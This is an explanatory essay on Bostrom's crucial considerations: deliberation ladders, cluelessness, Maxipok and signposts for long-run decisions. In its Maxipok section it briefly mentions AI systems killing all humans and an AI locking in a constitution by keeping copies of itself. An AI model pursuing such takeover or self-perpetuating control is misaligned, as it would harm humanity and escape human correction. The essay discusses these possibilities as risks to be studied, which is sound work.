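Some ladders may arise from the order in which people add up considerations. Suppose six considerations are worth +5, −8, +6, −7, +9 and −10. In that order, the running total is 5, −3, 3, −4, 5 and −5, and the verdict reverses five times. If the three favourable considerations come first, the total is 5, 11, 20, 12, 5 and −5, and the verdict reverses only once, though the final answer is the same. Someone who listed all the pros and cons before giving any verdict would see no reversals.

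Perfect alternation is also a little suspicious. If each new consideration were equally likely to favour either side, seven in a row would alternate only one time in 64. Bostrom presumably left out considerations that merely reinforced the current verdict because he was illustrating reversals. People may also look for objections to whatever they have just concluded.

But some arguments cannot be reordered this way. The point about when preparation starts makes sense only as a reply to the claim that extra money leaves less time to prepare. One explanation that fits such cases comes from a commenter on the EA Forum's copy of Bostrom's talk, who suggested that human minds are good at additive problems, where each option has its own payoff, and bad at multiplicative ones, where one finding can affect the payoff of everything else. A new term in a sum may be too small to matter, but changing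 the sign of one factor in a product reverses the result, however many other factors there are. Suppose money speeds up a project, a faster project leaves less time to prepare, and less preparation means more danger. If any one of those links turns out to run the other way, the money makes people safer.

Reducing a mixed assessment to a yes or no can also make it look unstable. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) assessed atomically precise manufacturing, roughly the technology Drexler had in mind, separately for wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel. They found positive effects on wealth and the environment, among others. A reader who accepted those two findings could later learn of a danger in another sector without revising either. The reversals appear when someone combines all the sectors into one verdict. A funder has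 to decide, but may have better options than approving or rejecting the whole field, such as paying only for defensive research.

Motivated stopping, or ending an inquiry once it reaches a welcome answer, can explain where people stop deliberating. A citizen who would rather stay home can keep thinking until they find an argument against voting, then stop. The nanotechnology ladder also ends with an agreeable conclusion, which is to be friends with the scientists.

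### Why trust the step where one stops?

Bostrom said the voting ladder ended only because "we ran out of steam", and asked how much reason anyone has to believe the conclusion they have temporarily reached. The latest verdict has the advantage that it can take more into account than earlier ones, but only if people carry forward what they have learned. Someone who only answers the last objection may forget the benefits considered at the start of the ladder.

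Running out of doubts is not enough reason to stop deliberating. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* discusses people who revise their moral views until the views are consistent and they feel no urge to change them further. They then judge the finished morality by its own standards, and a mistake at the start can lead them to settle on the wrong answer. Likewise, the hiker with the loose magnet might have read the compass very carefully and been quite satisfied with the result.

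Chess programs face a similar problem because they cannot calculate every line to the end of the game. A program that stops halfway through an exchange may score itself a queen ahead when it is about to lose its own queen. Programmers therefore use quiescence search, which continues past the usual depth until no captures or similar upheavals are pending. Bostrom mentions this technique on his slide of partial remedies. Applied to arguments, it would mean continuing until every serious objection has been answered. However, nobody can list the objections not yet thought of in the way a chess program can list the available captures.

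The reader on the EA Forum proposed watching the size of the corrections. If they get smaller, that suggests less remains to be found. If they stay large, further inquiry is probably very valuable. This test is sensible but fallible, since small corrections may only mean that everyone is refining the same mistaken picture.

GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) gives a more general reason for caution. The charity evaluator contrasts reasoning from a single chain of best guesses with weighing several perspectives and limiting the influence of the less certain ones. One example of a chain is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the preservation of people at death in the hope of reviving them later. The case has ten propositions, each with a probability of 50–80%, so the chance that all ten hold is between about 0.1% and 11%. If Hanson has overlooked a further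 condition with a probability of one in 100,000, that estimate is 100,000 times too high.

People at the end of a ladder need what GiveWell calls robustness, roughly the odds that a view would stay the same if they had more information, more perspectives or more intelligence. GiveWell looks for it by checking whether different kinds of evidence agree, such as expert opinion and the track record of similar organizations. This helps less with nanotechnology, where there is little track record to consult. Limiting the influence of strange arguments also risks ignoring a correct one, and GiveWell accepts that reasoning from a single chain of argument is better at producing new insights.

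People can at least check how much a verdict depends on the latest argument. Suppose responsible developers do have a secure lead in nanotechnology. Extra funding is then a bad idea unless the argument about superintelligence is wrong and the argument about preparation is right. If each argument has an even chance of being right, independently of the other, there is a one-in-four chance of that combination. The verdict against funding is therefore more robust than the repeated reversals suggest, although this calculation covers only the arguments considered so far.

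Sometimes a deadline determines the outcome. A citizen who is still thinking when the polls close has not voted. A funder can usually take another year to think about nanotechnology, but the project goes unfunded in the meantime, as the opponents of funding wanted.

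## How to act when further reversals are likely

Bostrom closed the talk with six suggestions for people who suspect they have not yet found every crucial consideration. He said he had no "crisp answer", only some plausible things to try "a little bit of".

### Waiting and analysing

Bostrom first advised against acting hastily, especially in ways that can't be undone, because people who do so can't use what they learn later. Suppose a donor thinks a project has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Funding it today has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20. If a year of study would settle the question, the donor could wait and fund the project only if it proved good, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = +60. Waiting is better unless the chance of losing the opportunity during the year is more than two in three.

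A donor who waits and learns nothing risks losing the opportunity for no benefit. Waiting can also be irrevocable, since a government that puts off preparing for a pandemic cannot make up the lost time once the disease is spreading. The advice best supports pilot projects and other commitments that people can drop.

Bostrom's second suggestion was to pay for more analysis to "find and assemble" the missing considerations. In the donor's case, waiting is worthwhile because of the year of study. Bostrom said this was why he did the work he did, so he was also recommending his own field. Nobody knows how many considerations are missing or what it would cost to find them. More information should help on average, but a little analysis can leave people worse off than none. If two undiscovered considerations would cancel out, someone who finds only one of them will switch from the right answer to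 the wrong one.

### How far to shrink a surprising verdict

Bostrom suggested that utilitarians who meet a new argument with radical implications should change their estimates less radically than they may first be inclined to, because new crucial considerations keep turning up and some will undercut that argument.

Suppose a verdict is worth +100 if it stands, and has probability p of being flipped to −100 by something not yet discovered. Its expected value is

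100(1 − p) − 100p = 100(1 − 2p).

The verdict is worth +20 at p = 0.4 and nothing at p = 0.5. Above 0.5, its value is negative, so anyone who thinks a flip is that likely should already favour the opposite course.

Several possible flips shrink the expected value much faster. If there are three independent chances of a flip, each with probability 0.3, each one multiplies the expected value by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Together they multiply it by 0.4³ = 0.064, reducing the original +100 to +6.4. Two flips cancel out, so the original verdict survives if there are no flips (probability 0.343) or two (0.189), for a total probability of 0.532.

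An estimate should be shrunk now, before anyone has found the flaw, because it should already include any predictable revision. If a donor values a project at +100 today but expects, on average, to value it at +20 after another year's reading, the +100 leaves out something the donor already knows. An investor who expected a share to fall from £100 to £20 tomorrow would not pay £100 for it today. In general, today's expected value should equal the probability-weighted average of the values one might hold tomorrow. People can still expect to change their minds. A donor who starts at +20 and will learn next year whether the project is worth +100 or −100 is certain to revise the estimate, but the average revision is zero.

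A donor who has already allowed for undiscovered flaws should therefore not shrink the estimate again. Shrinking the estimate doesn't always justify keeping the old plan, either. The gain-of-function scientist, for example, should stop the research even while thinking that the argument against it is probably wrong. The formula also assumes that a flip leaves the size of the stakes unchanged. A 10% chance of a flip from +100 to −1,000 would bring the expected value down to −10.

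Multiplying the value of every option by the same factor does not change their ranking. At p = 0.4, two long-run projects worth 100 and 80 become worth 20 and 16, so the first is still better. The ranking can change when some options are less likely to flip. A familiar project worth +10 with a 5% chance of a flip has an expected value of +9, which is more than the +6.4 left after three chances of a flip. But if the indirect effects of saving lives outweigh the direct ones, familiar projects may be no less likely to flip.

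The hardest part is estimating p. One could count how often past verdicts have reversed, but the count depends on what qualifies as a crucial consideration. People also remember dramatic reversals better than verdicts that held, and reversals that share a cause are not independent.

### Other values, nearer goals and wiser institutions

Bostrom recommended that people unsure whether utilitarianism is correct imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being true. The delegates debate and bargain, and the person does what they decide. Suppose someone assigns a 60% probability to utilitarianism and 40% to a theory on which honesty matters more than results. If the delegates only voted on each question, the utilitarians would win every time. If they can bargain, the minority can support spending to reduce extinction risk in return for a rule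 against misleading donors, and the utilitarians lose little by accepting that rule.

Bostrom liked the parliamentary model because it seemed unlikely to have "a totally crazy implication". It also avoids stating an exchange rate between the theories' units of value. But the outcome depends on how the delegates bargain and what happens if they cannot agree, and Bostrom offered the parliament only as a metaphor. Nor can the model settle factual questions, such as whether economic growth raises the risk of extinction.

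He also suggested leaning towards "near-term and convenient objectives". Someone who is partly an egoist and partly an altruist might give the egoist more say while the altruist is stuck on a deliberation ladder. This is an odd principle if the altruistic goal matters as much as before. A doctor who cannot tell which of two drugs would save a patient does not gain a reason to play golf, although playing golf would not harm the patient if the doctor really had no way to find out. The suggestion also gives people a motive to say they are confused.

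Finally, Bostrom wanted civilization to get better at deliberating wisely about these questions. He thought it should focus less on acquiring powers than on becoming more inclined to use them well. Wiser successors could find considerations that people now miss, and act on them. He called the idea "quite vague" and granted that a further crucial consideration could count against it. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as wise, and an institution that deliberates better might pursue a bad aim more competently.

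### The challenge from cluelessness

Much of this advice assumes that people can tell, at least roughly, which actions make the world better in expectation. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman began a line of argument that casts doubt on this assumption. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out the first three steps below, and an EA Forum essay also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* gives the rest.

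1. Actions that affect who will exist usually have enormous consequences that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important actions affect who will exist, and a great many trivial ones help to cause actions that do.
3. So the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.
4. We therefore have no idea what reasons for action the consequences give us.
5. An adequate ethical theory must be able to guide us.
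6. So consequentialism is not an adequate ethical theory.

Mogensen (2019) illustrates the worry in *Maximal cluelessness* with a priest's story. According to the priest, Johann Kühberger told him that as a boy he had rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts the first three steps. Helping an old lady across the road delays strangers by a few seconds. This delay changes which children some of them conceive, and those children's lives change others. The good and bad effects will not neatly cancel. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n. For 10,000 effects, it is about 100, far more than the benefit of one safe crossing.

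However, Greaves rejects the fourth step, because people can still compare expected values. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her on the kerb does. We should give the two stories equal probability, so they make no difference to the comparison.

This reply relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If you know only that I will take a book from my shelf, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves responds that some restricted version must be true, since the standard statistics of medical trials depend on one, and that it clearly applies to the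 matching stories about the old lady. The reply seems strong in this case, although *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between such cases and harder ones.

Greaves calls the harder cases complex cluelessness. In these cases, there are some reasons to think that one action's unforeseen effects would tend to be substantially better and other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and it is unclear how to weigh the two sets against each other. Her main example is mosquito nets. Saving children's lives may raise the population, or lower it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might strain resources or produce more inventors. Outside funding for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments are not matched by equally strong opposites, so the principle of indifference does not cancel them.

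Mogensen applies this to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. The average wish costs about $7,500, while the nets save a young child's life for about $4,500. The nets look far better until one includes the long-run effects.

Mogensen suggests that evidence this thin does not justify a single probability for each outcome. A reasonable person might instead hold a set of probabilities, which philosophers call imprecise credences. Under the maximality rule, that person should prefer one option only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) assigns numbers to Mogensen's example. The nets are worth 10 to one child and the wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations get 50 if resources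 last and −100 if they run out. Suppose the probability that resources run out is 30% with the wish and anywhere from 10% to 80% with the nets.

| Expected value | Child at risk of malaria | Child hoping for a wish | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 35 | −60 to 45 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The nets have a higher total than the wish if the probability of running out is below 36% and a lower total if it is above, so the maximality rule permits either donation. Kollin and colleagues start the range for the nets at 30%, but then the nets could never leave future generations better off than the wish, so there would be no cluelessness about those generations. The example needs a lower starting point, such as the 10% used here.

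Mogensen doubts that projects aimed directly at the long-run future do any better, because there is so little evidence that they work.

### When nobody can list what is missing

A donor who worries about population growth has a specific concern in mind, but *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) considers possibilities that people have not thought of or can imagine only in outline. For example, "humanity settles the galaxy" covers a vast range of futures, some wonderful and some terrible, and nobody can list them all or say how good each would be.

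In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) gives the argument three premises. The normative premise is that an impartial altruist may prefer one action to another only if they have grounds to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give the first a higher expected value. The conceptual premise is that a sufficiently coarse understanding of the consequences provides no such grounds. The empirical premise is that our understanding is this coarse for any two actions. If all three hold, nobody can justify preferring any action to another on impartial grounds.

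DiGiovanni's evidence for the empirical premise includes effective altruists' record of finding considerations that reverse the sign of a project's value. Bostrom cited the same kind of discovery as a reason to shrink estimates. They disagree over whether anyone can say how much to shrink them. If a donor has no reason to favour any value of p between 0.2 and 0.7, the formula 100(1 − 2p) gives anything from +60 to −40, and the donor still can't tell whether to go ahead after shrinking the estimate.

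DiGiovanni argues that we can't ignore unknown considerations by assuming they are as likely to help as to harm. Each newly discovered possibility should change what we expect of the undiscovered ones, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the balance stayed exact. Robi Rahman, a commenter, objected that any information that upsets the balance must point somewhere, so people should move their estimates that way. DiGiovanni replied that it points in several directions at once and nobody knows how to weigh them, which is Greaves's third condition applied to unknown considerations.

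### Replies

A believer in precise credences would tell the donor to pick a value of p, on the view that a rational person settles on some probabilities, however rough, and uses them to determine which action is better. Greaves says this response may be correct.

Mogensen discusses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose someone offers you two bets in quick succession. Bet A pays $15 if tomorrow is dry and costs $10 if it rains, and bet B does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. If h is the probability of rain, the expected value is 15 − 25h dollars for bet A and 25h − 10 dollars for bet B. These add up to 5 for any single h, so at least one bet is worth taking. But if your probabilities of rain range from 30% to 70%, each bet's expected value ranges from −$2.50 to $7.50, and the maximality rule permits you to refuse both. Mogensen notes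 that if refusing both is irrational, individually rational choices can add up to an irrational sequence.

The bets are a serious problem for the maximality rule, but they do not show that a precise guess about the far future is any good. At p = 0.49 the donor's project is worth +2, and at p = 0.51 it is worth −2, so the decision may depend on a difference in probability that no evidence supports. DiGiovanni objects that such numbers are arbitrary, even if they are easy to produce.

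In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), David Thorstad and Mogensen proposed that people compare actions by rules of thumb instead of explicit expected values. An aid agency, for example, might use the rule "fund what has worked in several countries". In a field with little data, a simple rule can outperform an elaborate model that fits chance patterns in past data. DiGiovanni objects that a rule's recommendation is not an impartial reason until somebody explains why the rule tracks total consequences. The agency can check whether its rule saves lives over five years, but not whether it improves the next million years. Burch-Brown had earlier defended a similar approach against Lenman in *Clues for Consequentialists*, arguing on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences. This argument also requires the tendency to hold for effects that nobody has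 observed.

In his 2014 GiveWell essay on sequence and cluster thinking, Holden Karnofsky recommends limiting how much any one argument can contribute. For example, a chain of reasoning might value a project at +1,000, while its track record suggests −20 and expert opinion −30. The plain average is about +317. If no perspective may count for more than 40 in either direction, the average falls to about −3, and a donor would decline to fund the project. Karnofsky expects corrections for missing factors to move estimates towards the ordinary more often than away from it. The limit is a sensible defence against a single bad argument, but it helps less with cluelessness, because all three perspectives may omit the same long-run effects.

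Kollin and colleagues accept imprecise credences but try to save the ordinary verdict about the nets by bracketing, or setting aside, the consequences about which we are clueless. Bottom-up bracketing leaves out each beneficiary for whom it is unclear which option is better and adds up the effects on the rest. In the table, this removes future generations, and the nets come out ahead by 10 to 1. Top-down bracketing uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for which the comparison is clear. Here the largest such group is the two children, so the nets come out ahead again.

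Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can lead to different choices. Suppose a programme will certainly benefit one of two villages by 10 units and harm the other by 5, but nobody has any idea which, and it will also harm a third village by 1. The total gain is 4 either way. Bottom-up bracketing sets aside the first two villages, because the programme might be good or bad for each, and rejects the programme because it harms the third. Top-down bracketing keeps all three, because their combined gain is certain, and accepts the programme. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason, while *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the other method as a response centred on individual people.

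Both methods can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone who naively followed such a ranking could make a series of trades that leaves them worse off, though Kollin and colleagues offer a version for sequences of choices that avoids this. DiGiovanni, a co-author of the bracketing paper, has a more basic doubt because the way people group effects into those they can and cannot weigh seems arbitrary. If bracketing works, it favours helping people in the near term over trying to steer the distant future, and it would give Bostrom's suggestion about nearer goals an altruistic basis, which his mixture of egoism and altruism did not provide.

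The argument may prove too much. Greaves points out that choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children also meets her three conditions, yet most people make such choices without despair. DiGiovanni replies that people understand everyday life far better than the cosmos and have a record of success to go on. This reply is fair for many decisions, but less so for choosing a degree, since nobody finds out how their life would have gone with a different one. Despite his doubts, Mogensen is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are right, but he says he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

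### Can analysis or capacity-building escape the doubt?

The case for doing more research is weaker for a clueless altruist than for someone who already rejects the argument for cluelessness. With precise credences, free information can never lower the expected value of a decision, because one can always ignore it. But real research takes money and people from other work, and publishing it changes what others do. A study of how a new pathogen might spread could help both those who want to stop it and those who want to release it, and comparing these effects over the long run raises the same difficulty that made the altruist clueless. The guarantee for free information also depends on credences being precise. Mogensen cites work by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele showing that, when credences are imprecise, the maximality rule sometimes permits people to avoid free information.

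Cheap, private research has fewer side effects, and it might eventually remove the problem. DiGiovanni finds it plausible that much better evidence and concepts would let people compare some actions, though these look very hard to get.

Building civilization's capacity to deliberate is more exposed to reversals because it means changing institutions on a large scale. An effort to make one government wiser might also make it more powerful or provoke its rivals. DiGiovanni thinks that leaving matters to better-equipped successors fails for much the same reasons as acting directly. Elias Schmied, another commenter, still doubted that such side effects could outweigh the intuitive benefits of wisdom, cooperation and altruism. They disagree about how far ordinary experience is a reliable guide on a cosmic scale, and neither has a direct test of the question.

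DiGiovanni's conclusion is less of a problem for Bostrom's moral parliament, because it applies to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values but not to reasons of honesty or compassion. If the utilitarian delegates cannot tell which option is better, they can abstain and let the other delegates decide. A donor could then buy mosquito nets out of compassion for the children, without claiming that the purchase improves the next million years.

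DiGiovanni also suggests that researchers could already test forecasting methods in fields where crucial considerations have turned up at different rates, and see which methods remain reliable as the rate rises. For questions whose answers eventually become known, the results would give a donor a better estimate of p than a guess.

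## Maxipok and signposts: simpler targets for long-run decisions

A donor who cannot trace an action's effects over millions of years might instead aim for something that is easier to judge and tends to accompany good outcomes. Bostrom illustrated this with chess.

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead for each side means considering about 30¹², or 5 × 10¹⁷, lines of play. A chess program therefore searches a limited distance ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. A simple one adds up the value of each side's pieces, how freely they can move, how safe the king is and who controls the centre. Experienced players know that a side with these advantages tends to win, though none of them is the same as winning. Programmers can get the weight for each feature from human masters or through machine learning.

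Economists do something similar when they score a policy such as a tax plan by its effects on output, unemployment, equality and the environment, without trying to predict everything that follows from it. These quantities don't add up to moral goodness, but Bostrom thought they could usefully approximate it. He wanted similar measures for the long-run future.

The equivalent for long-run decisions would have weaker support, however. Chess players have seen millions of finished games, and governments have seen the results of many budgets, but nobody has seen how the history of a civilization ends, so researchers have to use argument to decide which features are worth counting.

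### Bostrom's rule of thumb

Bostrom's candidate was Maxipok, the rule that one should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He based it on a view of the present human condition as only temporarily stable. Given enough time, civilization will probably either fall into extinction, which is permanent, or reach technological maturity and spread through space, after which it could probably keep going. Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time or travel through space for even longer, but it can't hover for long, and saving fuel only prolongs the hovering. (He added that this was not an argument for burning fossil fuels.)

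Under maxipok, the goal is to minimise total existential risk over time. A policy that raised the risk by one percentage point this decade would therefore be worth adopting if it lowered the risk by three points later.

Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb "at best" and allowed two kinds of exception. Some futures might be so hellish that it would be worth accepting a little more existential risk to make them less likely. People might also be able to shift the course of history slightly for the better without preventing any catastrophe.

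The second exception had already caused a disagreement. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, pointed out that the small group of men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different one, and that the text has been hard to change since. If present choices can shape the far future in a similar way, then the enormous size of that future is a reason to improve those choices too, and does not by itself favour preventing catastrophes.

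Bostrom replied by email that one can always make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, until one arrives at "maximize expected good" and "perfect sterility". He agreed that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. He thought they might, because extinction is all or nothing and many sufficiently good civilizations might eventually approach the best possible course.

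### The challenge of 2026

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that futures probably don't divide so sharply, and that following Maxipok could therefore do harm. In their main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all times.

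Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it, and count a catastrophe as worth zero. If P₀ and K₀ are the figures without the world government and P₁ and K₁ the figures with it, forming the government changes the expected value of the future by

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

If K₀ is 100, this comes to 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the existential impact and the second the trajectory impact. Maxipok counts only the first term, so it recommends the world government even though the future would be better without it. The government would be worth forming only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

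To justify ignoring the second term, they say, one needs an assumption they call Dichotomy. It holds that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that no action can move the future anywhere else. They consider three reasons for believing it:

- **Convergence.** Any decent civilization might eventually discover what is good and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.
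- **A ceiling on value.** If a hundred billion happy people on an unspoiled Earth would already be nearly as good as possible, most futures in which humanity survives might be close to the best. But badness doesn't seem to have a matching floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Some surviving civilizations could then be far worse than nothing.
- **Extreme differences in quality.** If the best use of resources were thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, a future without it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the second, but people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus.

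They then give two general arguments against Dichotomy. The first is that different groups may divide space's resources among themselves. If groups with good values controlled 40% of the resources and the rest wasted theirs, the future would have about 40% of its possible value. The share could be anything from 0% to 100%, and people might be able to influence it before the division happens.

One might object that a division among very many groups would make futures more alike. If each of 10,000 equal groups independently had a 50% chance of using its share well, the total share used well would nearly always be between 49% and 51%. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can shift the clusters. If better education raised each group's chance from 50% to 55%, the value of the whole future would rise by a tenth.

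The second general argument is that nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true. Averaging a sharply divided set of possibilities with an evenly spread one gives something in between. The world government example shows how confident in Dichotomy we would need to be to follow Maxipok. Suppose that removing the risk of extinction is worth 1 unit whether or not Dichotomy is true, and that the loss of diversity has no lasting effect if Dichotomy is true but does 5 units of harm if it is false. If d is the probability of Dichotomy, forming the government is worth 1 − 5(1 − d), which is positive only if d is above 80%. This assumes that the stakes are equally high whether or not Dichotomy is true. MacAskill and Assadi accept that much higher stakes under Dichotomy could change the answer, but they warn that the same reasoning would give even more weight to still more extreme theories.

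Maxipok could also be right if the washing-out hypothesis holds for everything except existential catastrophes. MacAskill and Assadi reply that someone who believes this should care only about the survival of civilization, a narrower goal than Maxipok's. A civilization of AI systems that had killed all humans would still be descended from ours, so preventing such a takeover would not serve the narrower goal.

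They also doubt that the effects of everything else fade over time. They think a lock-in, meaning entry into some other persistent state, is at least as likely this century as extinction. An AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping copies of itself and checking them against the original. Groups that settled distant stars might be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, so the first division of territory could last. A dictator who held power for only ten years could use the time to secure twenty more, and by then have the AI needed to rule for good. These mechanisms are plausible, but the claim about their likelihood is a judgement unsupported by any calculation. An AI that kept learning might also come to interpret its constitution in ways its founders never intended.

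One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary on the EA Forum, objected that a rule of thumb can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people could use. MacAskill and Assadi had turned Maxipok into the general claim that, in the most important decisions, any action that achieves, say, 90% of the greatest possible benefit must also achieve nearly as large a share of the greatest possible benefit from reducing existential risk. The commenter doubted that Bostrom ever believed anything so strong, and suspected that most harmful lock-ins would destroy over 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another commenter thought that rival governments could more easily agree not to end the world than on which values to make permanent.

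The first commenter is right that a few exceptions don't discredit a rule of thumb, just as a winning queen sacrifice doesn't make it foolish to count pieces. But the world government is a recognisable type of exception, in which people make themselves safer by concentrating power. People should be wary of relying on Maxipok in such cases.

MacAskill and Assadi would replace the single focus on existential risk with "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This covers more of what matters but is harder to use, because working out whether a decision meets the threshold requires much of the calculation that Maxipok was meant to avoid. *Beyond Maxipok*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, keeps the aim of avoiding catastrophe and adds the aim of putting the future in the hands of people or institutions that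 reflect well and correct their mistakes. It warns against committing to any particular design for such institutions yet, and suggests encouraging truth-seeking and cooperation in the meantime.

### What makes a good signpost

A reader of the newsletter version of the summary told MacAskill and Assadi that Maxipok's main problem is that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. Slowing down AI might reduce it, but so might continuing development to let careful developers build advanced AI first. Bostrom had seen this difficulty in 2014 and proposed breaking the goal into more tangible quantities, which he called signposts.

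A good signpost must be visible from afar, so that people can easily tell whether an action raises or lowers it. People also need strong reasons to trust its sign, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. These requirements are in tension. "Maximize expected value" has a sign that no utilitarian could doubt, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two actions. Bostrom contrasted it with maximizing the number of people in the room where he was speaking. People could easily count the audience and think of ways to enlarge it, but they couldn't tell whether a fuller room would make the long-run future better.

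His own list of signs was "very tentative".

| Signpost | Bostrom's guess in 2014 | Reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Slower progress | AI would arrive sooner, and its makers would need less understanding |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings into a computer) | Less funding | Very uncertain; his colleagues disagreed |
| Biological cognitive enhancement | Faster progress | Discussed in *Superintelligence* |
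| AI | Somewhat slower than by default | More time to prepare |
| Leading AI project's lead over the next | Larger, ideally many years | The leader could slow down to add safety measures |
| Solutions to the problem of controlling AI | Faster progress | A safer transition to advanced AI |
| Effective altruism movement | "Faster, better growth" | "Robustly good" |
| International peace and cooperation | More | Less danger of using new technologies for war |
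| Synthetic biology | Slower progress | Existential risks, though it might help cognitive enhancement |
| Nanotechnology | Slower progress | The dangers in his deliberation ladder |
| Economic growth | Unknown | Informed people disagreed |
| Preventing small and medium catastrophes | Good at first sight, but unclear | Survivors might build better safeguards |

Several entries apply differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A technology with a negative sign may therefore still be desirable later. Bostrom expected the best possible world to include superintelligence, but he wanted people to gain more insight and learn to cooperate better first.

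The signs also depend on one another. Bostrom wanted slower hardware mainly because he wanted slower AI. If a nanotechnology disaster were imminent, he said, one might want to try AI as soon as possible, and faster hardware would then become desirable too. Counting these as separate judgements would overestimate the list's support.

### Three signposts in hindsight

The growth of effective altruism was one of the entries Bostrom was most confident about. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the movement's best-known members and largest donors. A New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The collapse deprived many charities of grants they had expected and badly damaged the movement's reputation.

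One disaster does not prove that the movement's growth was bad on balance, since that also depends on what the movement achieved. "Growth" covers numbers, money and standards of conduct, and some of these can rise while others fall. Bostrom had asked for better growth as well as faster growth, and outsiders can judge speed much more easily than quality. In 2021 anyone could see that FTX's founder was giving money away, but hardly anyone outside the company knew what it was doing with its customers' deposits.

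Bostrom's reason for wanting the leading AI project to have a long lead still looks sound. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that some safety problems may take years or decades to solve, and that racing developers would find it very hard to stop for that long. It adds that they would probably solve only the easiest problems, because noticing the harder ones requires moving slowly. At the end of 2026, no developer has the lead Bostrom hoped for. The strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level, and the best downloadable Chinese models are only months behind.

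A long lead is less clearly good. A developer several years ahead would have time to be careful, but could also impose its own values on everyone else. MacAskill and Assadi recommend ensuring that no single company or country predominates in governing advanced AI. Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe might therefore want a longer lead than someone who also cares about which values survive. Outsiders can roughly measure the gap between projects, so this signpost is fairly visible, but whether a long lead is good depends on who is ahead and what they intend to do.

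Bostrom declined to guess whether economic growth is good or bad for the long-run future, and later work supports his caution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a model in which growth first raises the risk of extinction and then lowers it, because people respond to the rising danger by spending more on safety. Suppose the dangerous period would last 100 years and the risk would average 0.2% a year. The total chance of extinction would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. If growth were twice as fast and people passed through each stage in half the time, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10%.

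This result depends on the danger eventually passing. The same work notes that countries might fail to coordinate on safety, or that AI systems might acquire permanent values before anyone recognised the danger of growth. For its own calculations, it instead tries a formula in which risk keeps rising as consumption grows. In that case, faster growth would bring the higher risks sooner without leading to a safe period. The speed of growth is easy to measure, but whether faster growth helps or harms the long-run future depends on how people will respond to dangers they have not yet faced.

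### Directions instead of destinations

Bostrom's signposts are for people who share a standard of value, but governments have to act for people who don't. For this situation, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) proposes a "vector field approach", named after the mathematical term for a space with an arrow attached to every point. Each point stands for a political or moral position, and its arrow shows how someone in that position should change their priorities if superintelligence is coming. The method does not require people to agree on an ideal society.

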